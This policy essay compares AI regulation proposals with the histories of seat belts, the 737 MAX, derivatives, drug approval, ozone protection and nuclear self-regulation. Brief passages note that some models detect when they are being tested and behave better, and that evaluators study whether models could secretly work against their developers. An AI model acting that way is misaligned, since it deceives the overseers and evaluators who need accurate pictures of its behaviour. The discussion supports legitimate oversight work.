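In the fall of 1955, Ford began advertising its new cars as safer than its rivals'. The 1956 models had stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to absorb the force of a crash, and buyers could add seat belts and a padded dashboard for $25. Ford spent a third of its advertising budget on safety. By March it had switched to advertisements about styling and performance, because Chevrolet, GM's main brand, was outselling it. The car industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell". The Henry Ford museum's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* similarly notes that selling safety did not increase sales.

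Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a history written for the federal road safety agency, checked the claim against sales figures. Ford's sales fell by 25.5% in 1956, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6%, and Ford's share of new registrations rose slightly, from 27.6% to 28.4%. About one buyer in seven ordered belts and 45% ordered padding, whereas only 4% had ordered power steering in its first year. Belt-buckle makers, which had mainly supplied the aircraft industry, had been delivering about 50 buckles a month when Ford suddenly wanted 1,000 a day.

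These figures refute the idea that the campaign was a disaster, but they don't show that it won customers. Chevrolet had restyled its cars in 1956 and Ford had hardly changed its own, so Ford might have lost share without the campaign, as some of its executives believed. Six buyers in seven turned down belts despite the expensive campaign. The University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022) adds that customers removed belts from their cars "in droves", and that many thought it safer to be thrown clear in a crash.

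Ronan also repeats a charge by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader that GM executives pressed Ford to end the campaign, fearing that talk of crashes would put people off cars in general. If that is true, customers' indifference explains less of Ford's retreat. Ronan blames the retreat for a ten-year delay and 200,000 deaths, but that death toll is surely too high. He multiplied Ford's estimate of 20,000 lives saved a year by ten, but that estimate assumed belts in every vehicle. A 1956 campaign could put belts only into new cars, and many people who had belts didn't wear them.

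The standard counterexample is Volvo, which introduced the three-point belt in 1959 and let its rivals copy the design. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) credits that decision with helping to make Volvo one of the best-known car brands. Volvo found customers who cared about safety, but its success didn't lead the big American carmakers to fit the same belt in every car.

The market had not put seat belts in every new car, and it took a law to do so. Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965, GM hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologize before a Senate subcommittee. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966 without a vote against it, and new cars had to have belts from 1968. As late as 1983, though, only about one driver in seven wore one.

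In 1969, regulators first proposed requiring protection that worked without any action by the driver, such as airbags. Successive administrations postponed or rewrote the requirement for more than a decade. Carmakers lobbied against airbags, but the public resisted safety measures too. Some 1974 models would not start until the people in front had buckled up, and drivers were so angry that within a year Congress banned regulators from requiring such a system. GM offered airbags in the mid-1970s and sold only about 10,000 cars with them, though critics said its dealers barely tried to sell them.

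A 1977 rule gave carmakers a choice between airbags and belts that fastened automatically. Carmakers planned to put easily detachable automatic belts in about 99% of cars. In 1981 the Reagan administration withdrew the rule, arguing that many people would detach the belts and the benefits might not justify a cost of about $1 billion. Insurance companies, which pay when people are hurt, sued. In 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously found the withdrawal arbitrary because the administration had never explained why it didn't simply require airbags. The Court wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". A new rule took effect in stages from 1987, and in 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year.

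The harm from this delay is harder to calculate than either side suggested. In 1977 the government expected automatic protection to save about 12,000 lives a year. It later estimated that front airbags saved about 50,000 lives in the three decades to 2017, and fewer than 3,000 in 2017, partly because most people wore belts by then. Early airbags also killed more than 290 people, many of them children. The carmakers were therefore right that the technology needed more work, although a firm deadline might have led them to do it sooner. Belts saved far more lives than airbags, especially after states began requiring their use in 1984.

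### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike the makers of leaded gasoline, aircraft manufacturers face strict safety law. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers in the United States. This law applied throughout the development of the 737 MAX, but Boeing's own employees did much of the checking.

Boeing began the project in response to Airbus. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling aircraft that would burn about 15% less fuel. The next summer American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, decided to order hundreds of Airbus planes. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, which would have taken years longer. It chose instead to put bigger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s.

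The 737 MAX's new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without pilot input. Boeing had told airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off the price of each plane if its pilots turned out to need it. Boeing therefore had a strong reason not to draw attention to a new system, and the FAA agreed to its request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

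The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees carry out some inspections on its behalf, because it could never hire enough engineers to do them all. It used to choose those employees itself, but under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and managed them. About 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 people at Boeing. Early in the MAX project, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016, 79 of 91. Of the Boeing employees doing this work who answered a survey that year, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure. In October 2018 Congress passed a law encouraging the FAA to delegate more.

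Three weeks later, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. FAA analysts calculated that without a fix the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency sent pilots instructions and let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. China grounded the plane the next day. The United States did the same two days later and kept it grounded for 20 months. Boeing lost about $20 billion, far more than it could have saved by avoiding simulator training.

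Investigators disagreed about how much delegation mattered. The House transportation committee's 2020 report blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Earlier that year, a panel appointed by the secretary of transportation had found that the delegation system was sound and that certifying the MAX as an entirely new plane would not necessarily have made it safer. Indonesian investigators also found mistakes by the airline's mechanics and crew.

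The panel was right that more inspectors might have missed the fault, because Boeing had made MCAS about four times as powerful late in development and key FAA officials didn't know. But this is also an argument against delegation, since a regulator that had tested the system itself would have depended less on what Boeing chose to mention. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in which employees Boeing could appoint to do delegated work and required manufacturers to disclose software like MCAS. The FAA had already taken back the final inspection of each new MAX, but it returned part of that task to Boeing in September 2025.

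### Derivatives and bank rules

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a loan. By the 1990s banks were trading trillions of dollars' worth of derivatives in private deals, and no regulator could see the whole market. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who headed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a paper in which she asked whether it needed rules. The Treasury secretary, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission objected publicly the same day, saying even raising the question could cast doubt on existing contracts. Congress then barred Born's agency from acting for six months.

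The danger became visible that September, when Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund with enormous derivatives positions, nearly collapsed. The Federal Reserve persuaded 14 banks to rescue it with $3.6 billion. The rescue worked, and in December 2000 Congress barred regulators from overseeing most private derivatives. The law also stopped states from applying their gambling laws to these contracts. Supporters argued that large financial firms could judge their own risks, and that strict rules would drive the business to London. Banks and dealers benefited as the market grew about sevenfold by mid-2008.

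The insurer AIG was one of the biggest sellers, promising to cover losses on mortgage investments without setting aside enough money to pay. When housing prices fell, the government had to commit up to $182 billion to keep AIG from failing. The government eventually got that money back with a profit. The wider financial crisis cost American households about $11 trillion in wealth, and unemployment reached 10%.

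The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission split over how much of this to attribute to the 2000 law. Its majority, all appointed by Democrats, called the law "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". Three of the four Republican appointees put more weight on a worldwide credit bubble, noting that banks had also failed in countries with different rules. The fourth blamed federal housing policy. The dissenters have a good case about the origin of the losses, since derivatives didn't cause people to take out mortgages they couldn't repay. But requiring AIG to put up collateral would have limited how many promises it could sell, and probably the size of its rescue.

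In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which brought most derivatives under regulation and imposed stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018, when the economy was strong, Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion with votes from both parties, though the Federal Reserve could still apply some of the rules to banks above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had asked Congress for a higher threshold in 2015, grew to about $209 billion in assets. It failed in March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. The failure cost the national deposit insurance fund an estimated $20 billion.

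In its review, the Federal Reserve mainly blamed the bank's managers, but also found that the looser rules and less assertive supervision had contributed. The old rules would have required the bank to hold more assets that it could sell quickly. Defenders of the 2018 law reply that supervisors already had the power to act and had 31 unresolved complaints about the bank when it failed. They add that the official stress tests at the time assumed falling interest rates, whereas rising rates caused the failure. The loosening therefore probably made the failure more likely without being its main cause.

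### Where AI resembles these cases

The 737 MAX is the closest precedent for current rules on frontier models. Boeing was rushing to respond to a rival's launch, and its own employees judged whether the plane was safe. California and New York let developers write their own safety plans and test their own models, so they have started roughly where aviation ended up after decades of delegating safety checks to manufacturers. AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors, but the auditors will report to the companies' boards, much as Boeing's inspectors answered to its managers. AI harms could be harder to detect and contain than plane crashes, however. After a crash, investigators can recover the flight recorder and regulators can ground every similar plane. If a criminal made a pathogen with a chatbot's help, investigators might never trace it to the model, and a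 company can't recall a model it has released for download.

AI developers also control much of the evidence about their products, as the lead industry did. In the 1920s GM paid the federal Bureau of Mines to study leaded exhaust under a contract that let GM control when the results came out. An AI company could demand similar terms from evaluators in return for access to its models. Unlike Ethyl, the leading developers have so far published alarming findings about their own products and said openly that the technology could be catastrophic. Lead was also a proven poison with substitutes already on sale, whereas researchers still disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is and have no safer technology that does the same job. Lead is a better comparison for near-term harms that build up gradually, such as a chatbot's effect on millions of children, than for catastrophic ones.

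Arbel wants AI to have a "Volvo moment", and proposes tax credits, government contracts and prizes for companies that lead on safety. The history of seat belts gives this some support, since a belt cost the manufacturer about $5 and any rival could copy it. Cheap AI safeguards might spread in the same way, but Arbel concedes that nobody has yet invented an AI equivalent of the three-point belt. Seat belts also protect the person who pays for them, yet most of Ford's customers declined to buy them. An AI customer has less reason to pay for a safeguard that stops somebody else from building a weapon. The history of seat belts is also evidence against regulating only how people use AI, because belts saved the most lives after the law covered both the carmaker and the driver.

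AI resembles derivatives mainly in its politics. In 2000, supporters of light regulation warned that business would go abroad and wanted to override state law, as supporters of recent federal proposals on AI have done. Congress removed the states' rules without putting federal ones in their place, the outcome Khan fears for AI. Unlike the derivatives dealers, some leading AI developers are asking for binding rules. Also, when AIG failed, the government could lend it enough money to contain the damage, but no government could do the equivalent after a plague or a permanent loss of control over AI.

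In all four cases people eventually corrected at least part of the mistake, because the damage left them able to. This is a reason to set rules for AI's irreversible dangers earlier than Congress did for airbags or derivatives. But early rules can rest on bad estimates, such as the prediction that automatic protection in cars would save 12,000 lives a year. The scientists of 1926 sensibly proposed dealing with that problem by allowing the product and continuing to investigate it, but Congress never gave the surgeon general the money or the authority for the investigation.

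## Earlier technologies in which binding rules held, and AI proposals modelled on them

Twelve years after the surgeon general's committee reported on leaded gasoline, Congress gave federal officials the kind of power over medicines that the surgeon general had lacked over fuel. That law is still in force and has become much stronger. The treaty that protects the ozone layer and the American nuclear industry's system for policing its own plants have also lasted for decades. These are famous successes, so they can't show how often such rules survive, but they help explain what stopped companies and governments from abandoning these rules. Some of the main proposals for regulating AI copy institutions like these.

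### Medicines

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze, and added raspberry flavor. The company checked the taste and smell but not the safety, because no law required safety tests. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Federal officials could seize the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which meant it should have contained alcohol, but it had none.

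Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933. It passed one in June 1938, less than a year after the deaths. From then on, a company had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency didn't object within 60 days, sales could begin.

That deadline nearly allowed thalidomide onto the US market. In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell the sedative, which was already popular in West Germany. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence was thin and kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. In late 1961 doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 children worldwide. If Kelsey had missed a deadline, Merrell could have sold it legally. OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law would similarly let a developer release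 its model without an evaluation if the government ran out of time.

Merrell had also given more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to over 1,000 American doctors as an experiment, because the law barely regulated trials. Amendments passed in 1962 dealt with both problems. Companies now needed the FDA's explicit approval to sell a drug and had to follow rules on trials. They also had to show that the drug worked. The FDA then reviewed about 3,400 products already on sale and found roughly 1,000 ineffective.

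The requirement has lasted because nobody can win customers by ignoring it. A company that skips the trials can't legally sell its drug in the United States, whether it is based in Switzerland or New Jersey. The burden of proof is on the seller, so officials can stop a sale without first discovering a danger. Established drug companies also have some reason to defend the system, because approval persuades doctors to prescribe their products and keeps untested rivals off the market.

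The most serious criticism is that approval delays useful drugs, and that patients die unnoticed while they wait. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the 1962 amendments had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than they saved. Some of that fall had other causes. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had dropped about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also threefold in Britain, which had looser rules.

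The heart drug practolol shows how hard it is to estimate the harm done by delaying a drug. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that it could save 10,000 American lives a year if the FDA allowed it. Britain had allowed it, and doctors there then discovered that it could damage patients' eyes and abdomens, so its maker withdrew it from general use.

The FDA became faster, partly because AIDS activists protested at its headquarters in 1988. Since 1992 it has approved some drugs on early evidence, and companies have paid fees that let it hire more reviewers. The approval requirement survived because Congress and the agency could shorten reviews without exempting anyone from them. Amodei wants the FDA to prepare for many more drugs discovered with AI, for example by accepting computer simulations in place of some animal tests. He complains that a typical drug still takes seven or eight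 years to pass through the regulatory pipeline. Most of that time goes to trials rather than the agency's review, but even a one-year delay would span several generations of AI models.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, but it spent the next decade opposing regulation. It largely gave up its search for substitutes around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely and customers had no reason to pay more for them.

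In May 1985 British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The next year DuPont supported international limits on CFCs, before anyone had proved that they were the cause. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and American companies feared that Congress would restrict American producers but not their European rivals. DuPont could also make substitutes within several years, but these would cost more, so they would sell only if a law removed the cheaper product. International limits therefore suited DuPont better than limits on American companies alone, and perhaps better than no limits. In March 1988, six months after governments had agreed on the treaty, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether.

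That treaty, the Montreal Protocol, initially required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments turned the cut into a ban. Its members agreed not to trade CFCs with countries that stayed out, and later stopped buying products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that these trade limits changed each country's incentives. When few countries had joined, one that stayed out could take business from the members, but once most large economies had joined, it would lose its export markets.

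The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay for replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. China and India joined after the members agreed to create the fund. Every UN member state now belongs to the treaty.

Cheating is hard to hide because CFCs mix into air that anyone can sample. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace about half of the increase to eastern China. China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

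The United States also had good reason to act regardless of what other countries did. Cass Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the EPA expected American cuts alone to bring the country benefits of about $1.4 trillion, at a cost of $21 billion. Nobody has a comparably firm estimate for AI.

### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. It released little radiation, but the federal regulator temporarily shut other reactors of the same design, and utilities feared that a second accident at any plant could end the nuclear industry. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, is a history of how the utilities responded.

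By the end of the year, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the advice of a panel appointed by President Carter (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010). INPO's inspectors, some on loan from other utilities, visit and grade each plant about every two years. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the chief executives of all the utilities, so they know which of their colleagues is endangering the rest.

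Arbel cites INPO as evidence that a safety culture can come before regulation. INPO did go further than the rules of the time, but the government already licensed every reactor, and peer pressure was weak without that authority behind it. INPO complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found operators asleep on duty and shut the plant. INPO then told the company's board how badly its executives had managed the plant, and the top two soon left.

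Insurance gives nuclear utilities a financial stake in INPO membership and in each other's safety. The mutual company that insures plants against damage requires INPO membership. For harm to the public, each plant has only $500 million of private cover, less than the cover on a single airliner, according to Thomas (2026) in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. If damages exceed that cover, federal law requires the operators of all the other reactors to contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, so one utility's carelessness can cost the others a great deal.

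American nuclear plants produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s. The practices that prevent accidents also prevent breakdowns, so safety largely paid for itself. Still, neither INPO nor the regulator caught the damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's lid.

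Most of the utilities were also local monopolies, so, unlike AI developers, they could teach one another how to run safer plants without losing customers. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a similar institute for oil companies, to work alongside strong federal regulation. Oil companies, which do compete, instead set up a weaker body inside their trade association. INPO itself may now be in trouble. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several reactor startups are reluctant to join. A startup that has never run a reactor has less to lose from another company's accident than a utility with many reactors.

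### How AI compares

| Condition | Medicines | Ozone | Nuclear power | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible disaster or measurable damage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Few producers | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Affordable substitutes or safeguards | Partly | Yes | Yes | Only for some dangers |
| Compliance that others can check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| A penalty for staying outside | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

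Hundreds of companies made medicines in 1938, so a rule can last even in an industry with many producers. Having few producers helps when governments need the producers' cooperation, as they did with CFCs, but it matters less when officials control the only legal way to reach customers.

A visible disaster isn't enough to produce a binding rule. By 1925, leaded gasoline had caused widely known deaths, only one company sold it, and there was a possible substitute. But there was no binding federal limit for another half century, because the surgeon general lacked the power to impose one and Congress had no bill ready. When elixir sulfanilamide killed people in 1937, the Food and Drug Administration already existed and legislators had been debating a draft bill for four years. People who want AI rules are therefore right to write detailed bills before they have the votes.

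The clearest harms from AI so far are near-term ones, such as those in the chatbot lawsuits. The incidents of July 2026 alarmed governments, but nobody died. Amodei wants every frontier developer to act as if the attack on Hugging Face had been its own. Utilities reacted that way to Three Mile Island, but they couldn't take one another's customers, whereas a bank that loses faith in OpenAI can move to Anthropic. An accident at one AI developer threatens the others only if it brings restrictions on all of them.

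Few companies develop frontier AI models, but others follow closely. In July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, a cheaper model that rivaled those of OpenAI and Anthropic and set off a fall in AI stocks, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). DuPont's competitors needed chemical plants to make CFCs, whereas anyone with enough computers can run a published AI model and remove its safeguards.

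The biggest difference is the lack of substitutes. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens, or a chatbot that responds properly to a suicidal user, is much like a new refrigerant, because customers get nearly the same product for a little more money. But a more capable model has no substitute if the capability is the danger. A developer told to wait a year would have nothing comparable to sell. Rules that require particular safeguards therefore have a better chance of lasting than rules that slow development.

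Checking compliance with AI rules is also harder than sampling the air. Officials can find the enormous data centers that train frontier models, but they can't tell from outside what a company is training or how well it has tested the result. Even inspectors with full access lack reliable tests, because some models can detect when they are being tested and behave better.

Governments can penalize outsiders by denying them American customers or advanced chips. Rewards can have a similar effect. Arbel points out that Korean and Japanese manufacturers redesigned their products to qualify for American tax credits on energy efficiency, and he would give a similar credit to customers who buy AI that an independent body has certified as safe. Neither the penalties nor the credit would affect a criminal who downloads a model for free.

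Near-term harms would score differently on the conditions. The damage is often easier to see and the safeguards are cheaper, but compliance is hard to check when a rule covers every employer. A rule on companion chatbots meets more of the conditions because a small number of companies operate them. The success of child-safety laws and the collapse of broad discrimination laws fit that pattern.

### Testing before release, as for aircraft

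The US government has shown that it can stop a model. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that kept foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Claims Journal reports that both companies called the demands excessive for the dangers officials had identified. No law set out what either company had to prove or how long a decision would take. Developers now have their own reason to want a permanent institution, since without one they may face unpredictable intervention rather than none.

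That month Amodei called for a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, and Anthropic (2026) published the details in its Advanced AI Framework. The proposal would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law, and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. A company that trained a dangerous model on a smaller budget would be exempt, so Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on a model's abilities may eventually work better.

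Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months, plus a description of each significantly more capable model it released. It would hire a qualified outside evaluator, who would see the unredacted report, question the company and publish a review. An agency could act in four situations:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required documents and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
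3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from deploying new models until it corrected the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic suggests that, to prevent abuse of this power, legislators could require the agency to go to court for each remedy and forbid it to act on its own judgment of the risk.

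With those limits, the framework resembles aviation regulation less than Amodei's essay does. Boeing has to wait for certification, but under the most restrained version of the framework, a developer could release a model without waiting for approval. The agency would then have to find a violation and persuade a court. If the developer and its evaluator both missed a danger that the agency's own scientists had spotted, the agency could do nothing. The framework offers these limits as options, and they would protect a developer from an official with a political grudge. But they would also remove the requirement that has made drug approval so durable, that the seller wait while officials examine the evidence.

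In November Amodei's position became stricter. Parekh reports that he now wants government or licensed private testers to be able to block internal training as well as releases, and wants an assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use. These requirements would close a gap like the one that let Merrell hand out thalidomide before approval. Amodei also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

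Anthropic proposes fines for breaches that scale with worldwide revenue, but it names no percentage. California's maximum fine is $1 million. A ban on new models would probably hurt a company more than a fine. If an agency also suspended a model that brought in half of Anthropic's sales, the company would lose about $1.4 billion a month at its early-2026 revenue, assuming customers didn't switch to its other models.

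Competitive pressure would fall mostly on the evaluators. A developer in a hurry would look for the least demanding one, a practice Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping", and an evaluator that needed clients would have reason to be lenient. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. That would deal with much of the problem, but the 737 MAX showed that an aviation regulator can gradually hand its checks back to the manufacturer. Foreign competition would add to the pressure, since every delayed American release would give officials a reason to shorten the tests.

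Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported in June that these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The first point is already out of date, because the Senate has since considered bills that would grant comparable powers.

The framework doesn't cover discrimination, fraud or chatbots' effects on teenagers, but it would leave states free to regulate all of these. Complying with the federal rules would not protect developers from lawsuits under state law. In that respect, the framework is better for people who put near-term harms first than a federal law that overrides the states and offers nothing in return.

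### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator who receives a finished model can't see which problems the company noticed during training and ignored. Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators is meant to solve this, and two developers have begun versions of it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its assessments, though Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of work.

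OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of groups but argues that their access falls well short of Sam Altman's promise in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic. METR will look for misbehavior in a single training run, OpenAI's largest of its type. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.

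Future agreements may copy Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. These terms would make it hard to hide a serious finding completely, but readers might learn only that Apollo had a concern it couldn't publicly explain.

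None of these evaluators can block a release. If Anthropic or OpenAI ignored them, the consequence would be bad publicity, and if a company ended the arrangement, it would break a promise but no law. Bank supervisors have far more power. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its existing size because it had repeatedly abused customers, and kept that limit in place for seven years.

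Even so, the record of bank supervision is mixed. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out what its supervisors had missed. His 2009 report found that some supervisors stationed at large banks had become too deferential, and one employee told him this took only three weeks. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors identified many of the faults but didn't force the managers to correct them. Evaluators without legal powers will find it even harder to insist on corrections.

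The other weakness is that the company being evaluated pays the evaluator. Anthropic is paying Accenture, though it says pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also concedes that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. The FDA offers a way around the payment problem. Drug companies' fees now cover most of its spending on drug reviews, but Congress authorizes the fees, and a company that dislikes its reviewer can't hire another one. Critics still worry that the fees make the FDA too friendly to industry, but that is a milder problem than a company choosing its own evaluator.

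As long as companies can choose how much access to give evaluators, competition will tend to limit it. A company that shows evaluators more gives them more to criticize, while its rivals can show less and still advertise that they have evaluators. OpenAI's terms may be an early example, although a four-month trial could also lead to something better. A law requiring the same access from every developer would remove the disadvantage of being more open. It would also help other rules last, because evaluators could check, for example, that every developer was obeying a speed limit.

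The arrangement could cover near-term harms more easily than the aviation plan could, because someone with an employee's access can read both training logs and internal research on how teenagers use a chatbot. But OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so a company's treatment of children would get the same scrutiny only if a law or contract required it.

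### A self-regulating body with legal force

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers. Its members fund it, and its $1.3 billion budget is almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises it. According to Thomas, who studies at Harvard Law School, this differs from ordinary self-regulation because a firm must join FINRA to trade securities for customers. FINRA can also fine its members, suspend them or bar them for life, and the SEC can overrule it.

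In Thomas's version for AI, Congress would require every large developer to join a similar body and would create an agency to supervise it. The body could grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that in April 2026 included every major frontier developer except xAI. Members and independent directors would sit on the board. For example, if a new model scored above a set level on a test of biological dangers, the developer would have to run further tests, and the body could block the release if the results were poor. If the developer released the model anyway, the body could suspend it, impose fines and, in extreme cases, put the company out of business. The supervising agency might also be able to sue if the body did nothing.

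Small changes to the tests could take effect immediately, though the agency could reverse them, while larger ones would need public comment and approval. This is the plan's best feature, because a body that could rewrite a test in a week would have a better chance of keeping up with AI than Congress, which added proof of effectiveness to the drug law only after 24 years and a second disaster.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a gentler version in July 2026. Under his proposal, described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first, so nobody could block a release. Once the process had been shown to work, developers would have to take part to operate in the United States. Altman and Elon Musk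 of SpaceX, who rarely agree, both praised the idea, as did Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

The White House was already considering a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. Officials worked faster after Kimi K3 came out, because they wanted to give American companies more certainty. But David Sacks, who still advised the president, blamed the Chinese model's success on America "tying itself in knots", partly by seeking government approval of models. In September the companies signed the voluntary White House Accord instead.

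Compulsory membership would do most to protect safety spending from competition, since no member could gain by refusing the tests. It would also let rivals agree on standards without breaking antitrust law. Karnofsky mainly wanted to correct the design of Anthropic's policy, so Thomas overstates the case when he writes that competition left the company no choice but to drop its promise to pause. But a rule binding every developer would have made that promise much easier to keep.

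The danger is that competitive pressure would influence the board's decisions. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, and no broker dominates it. An AI body might have a dozen, including several of the world's richest companies, and those companies could vote for tests that all their models already passed. Thomas replies that a supervising agency can watch a dozen companies closely, and that compliance costs hardly matter to firms that already spend billions on computing. Both points are fair, though the first assumes an agency willing to confront the industry.

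FINRA's own history gives reason for caution. In 1994 researchers discovered that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding certain prices, which kept their profits high at customers' expense. FINRA's predecessor had failed to police them, so the SEC insisted on more public representation on its board. In November 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026), FINRA asked the SEC to allow a board with an industry majority. If that report is right, FINRA is trying to undo a safeguard 30 years after the scandal that led to it, when most people have forgotten why the safeguard exists.

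The Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry funding to banks paying the credit-rating agencies that approved their bad mortgage investments before 2008. Its writers, two of whom have advised federal agencies on AI, would let companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards. They also point out that, unlike FINRA, a body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies, and its findings could themselves be secrets that help an attacker.

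A constitutional question also arises, because courts limit how much government power Congress can give to a private group. Thomas would address this by giving the agency the final say on rules and penalties. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) presents a paper on the question by Kevin Frazier, who has warned against state AI laws for the Cato Institute but accepts that current safeguards against the gravest dangers are inadequate. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, allows such bodies a narrow role but argues that they can't replace public oversight.

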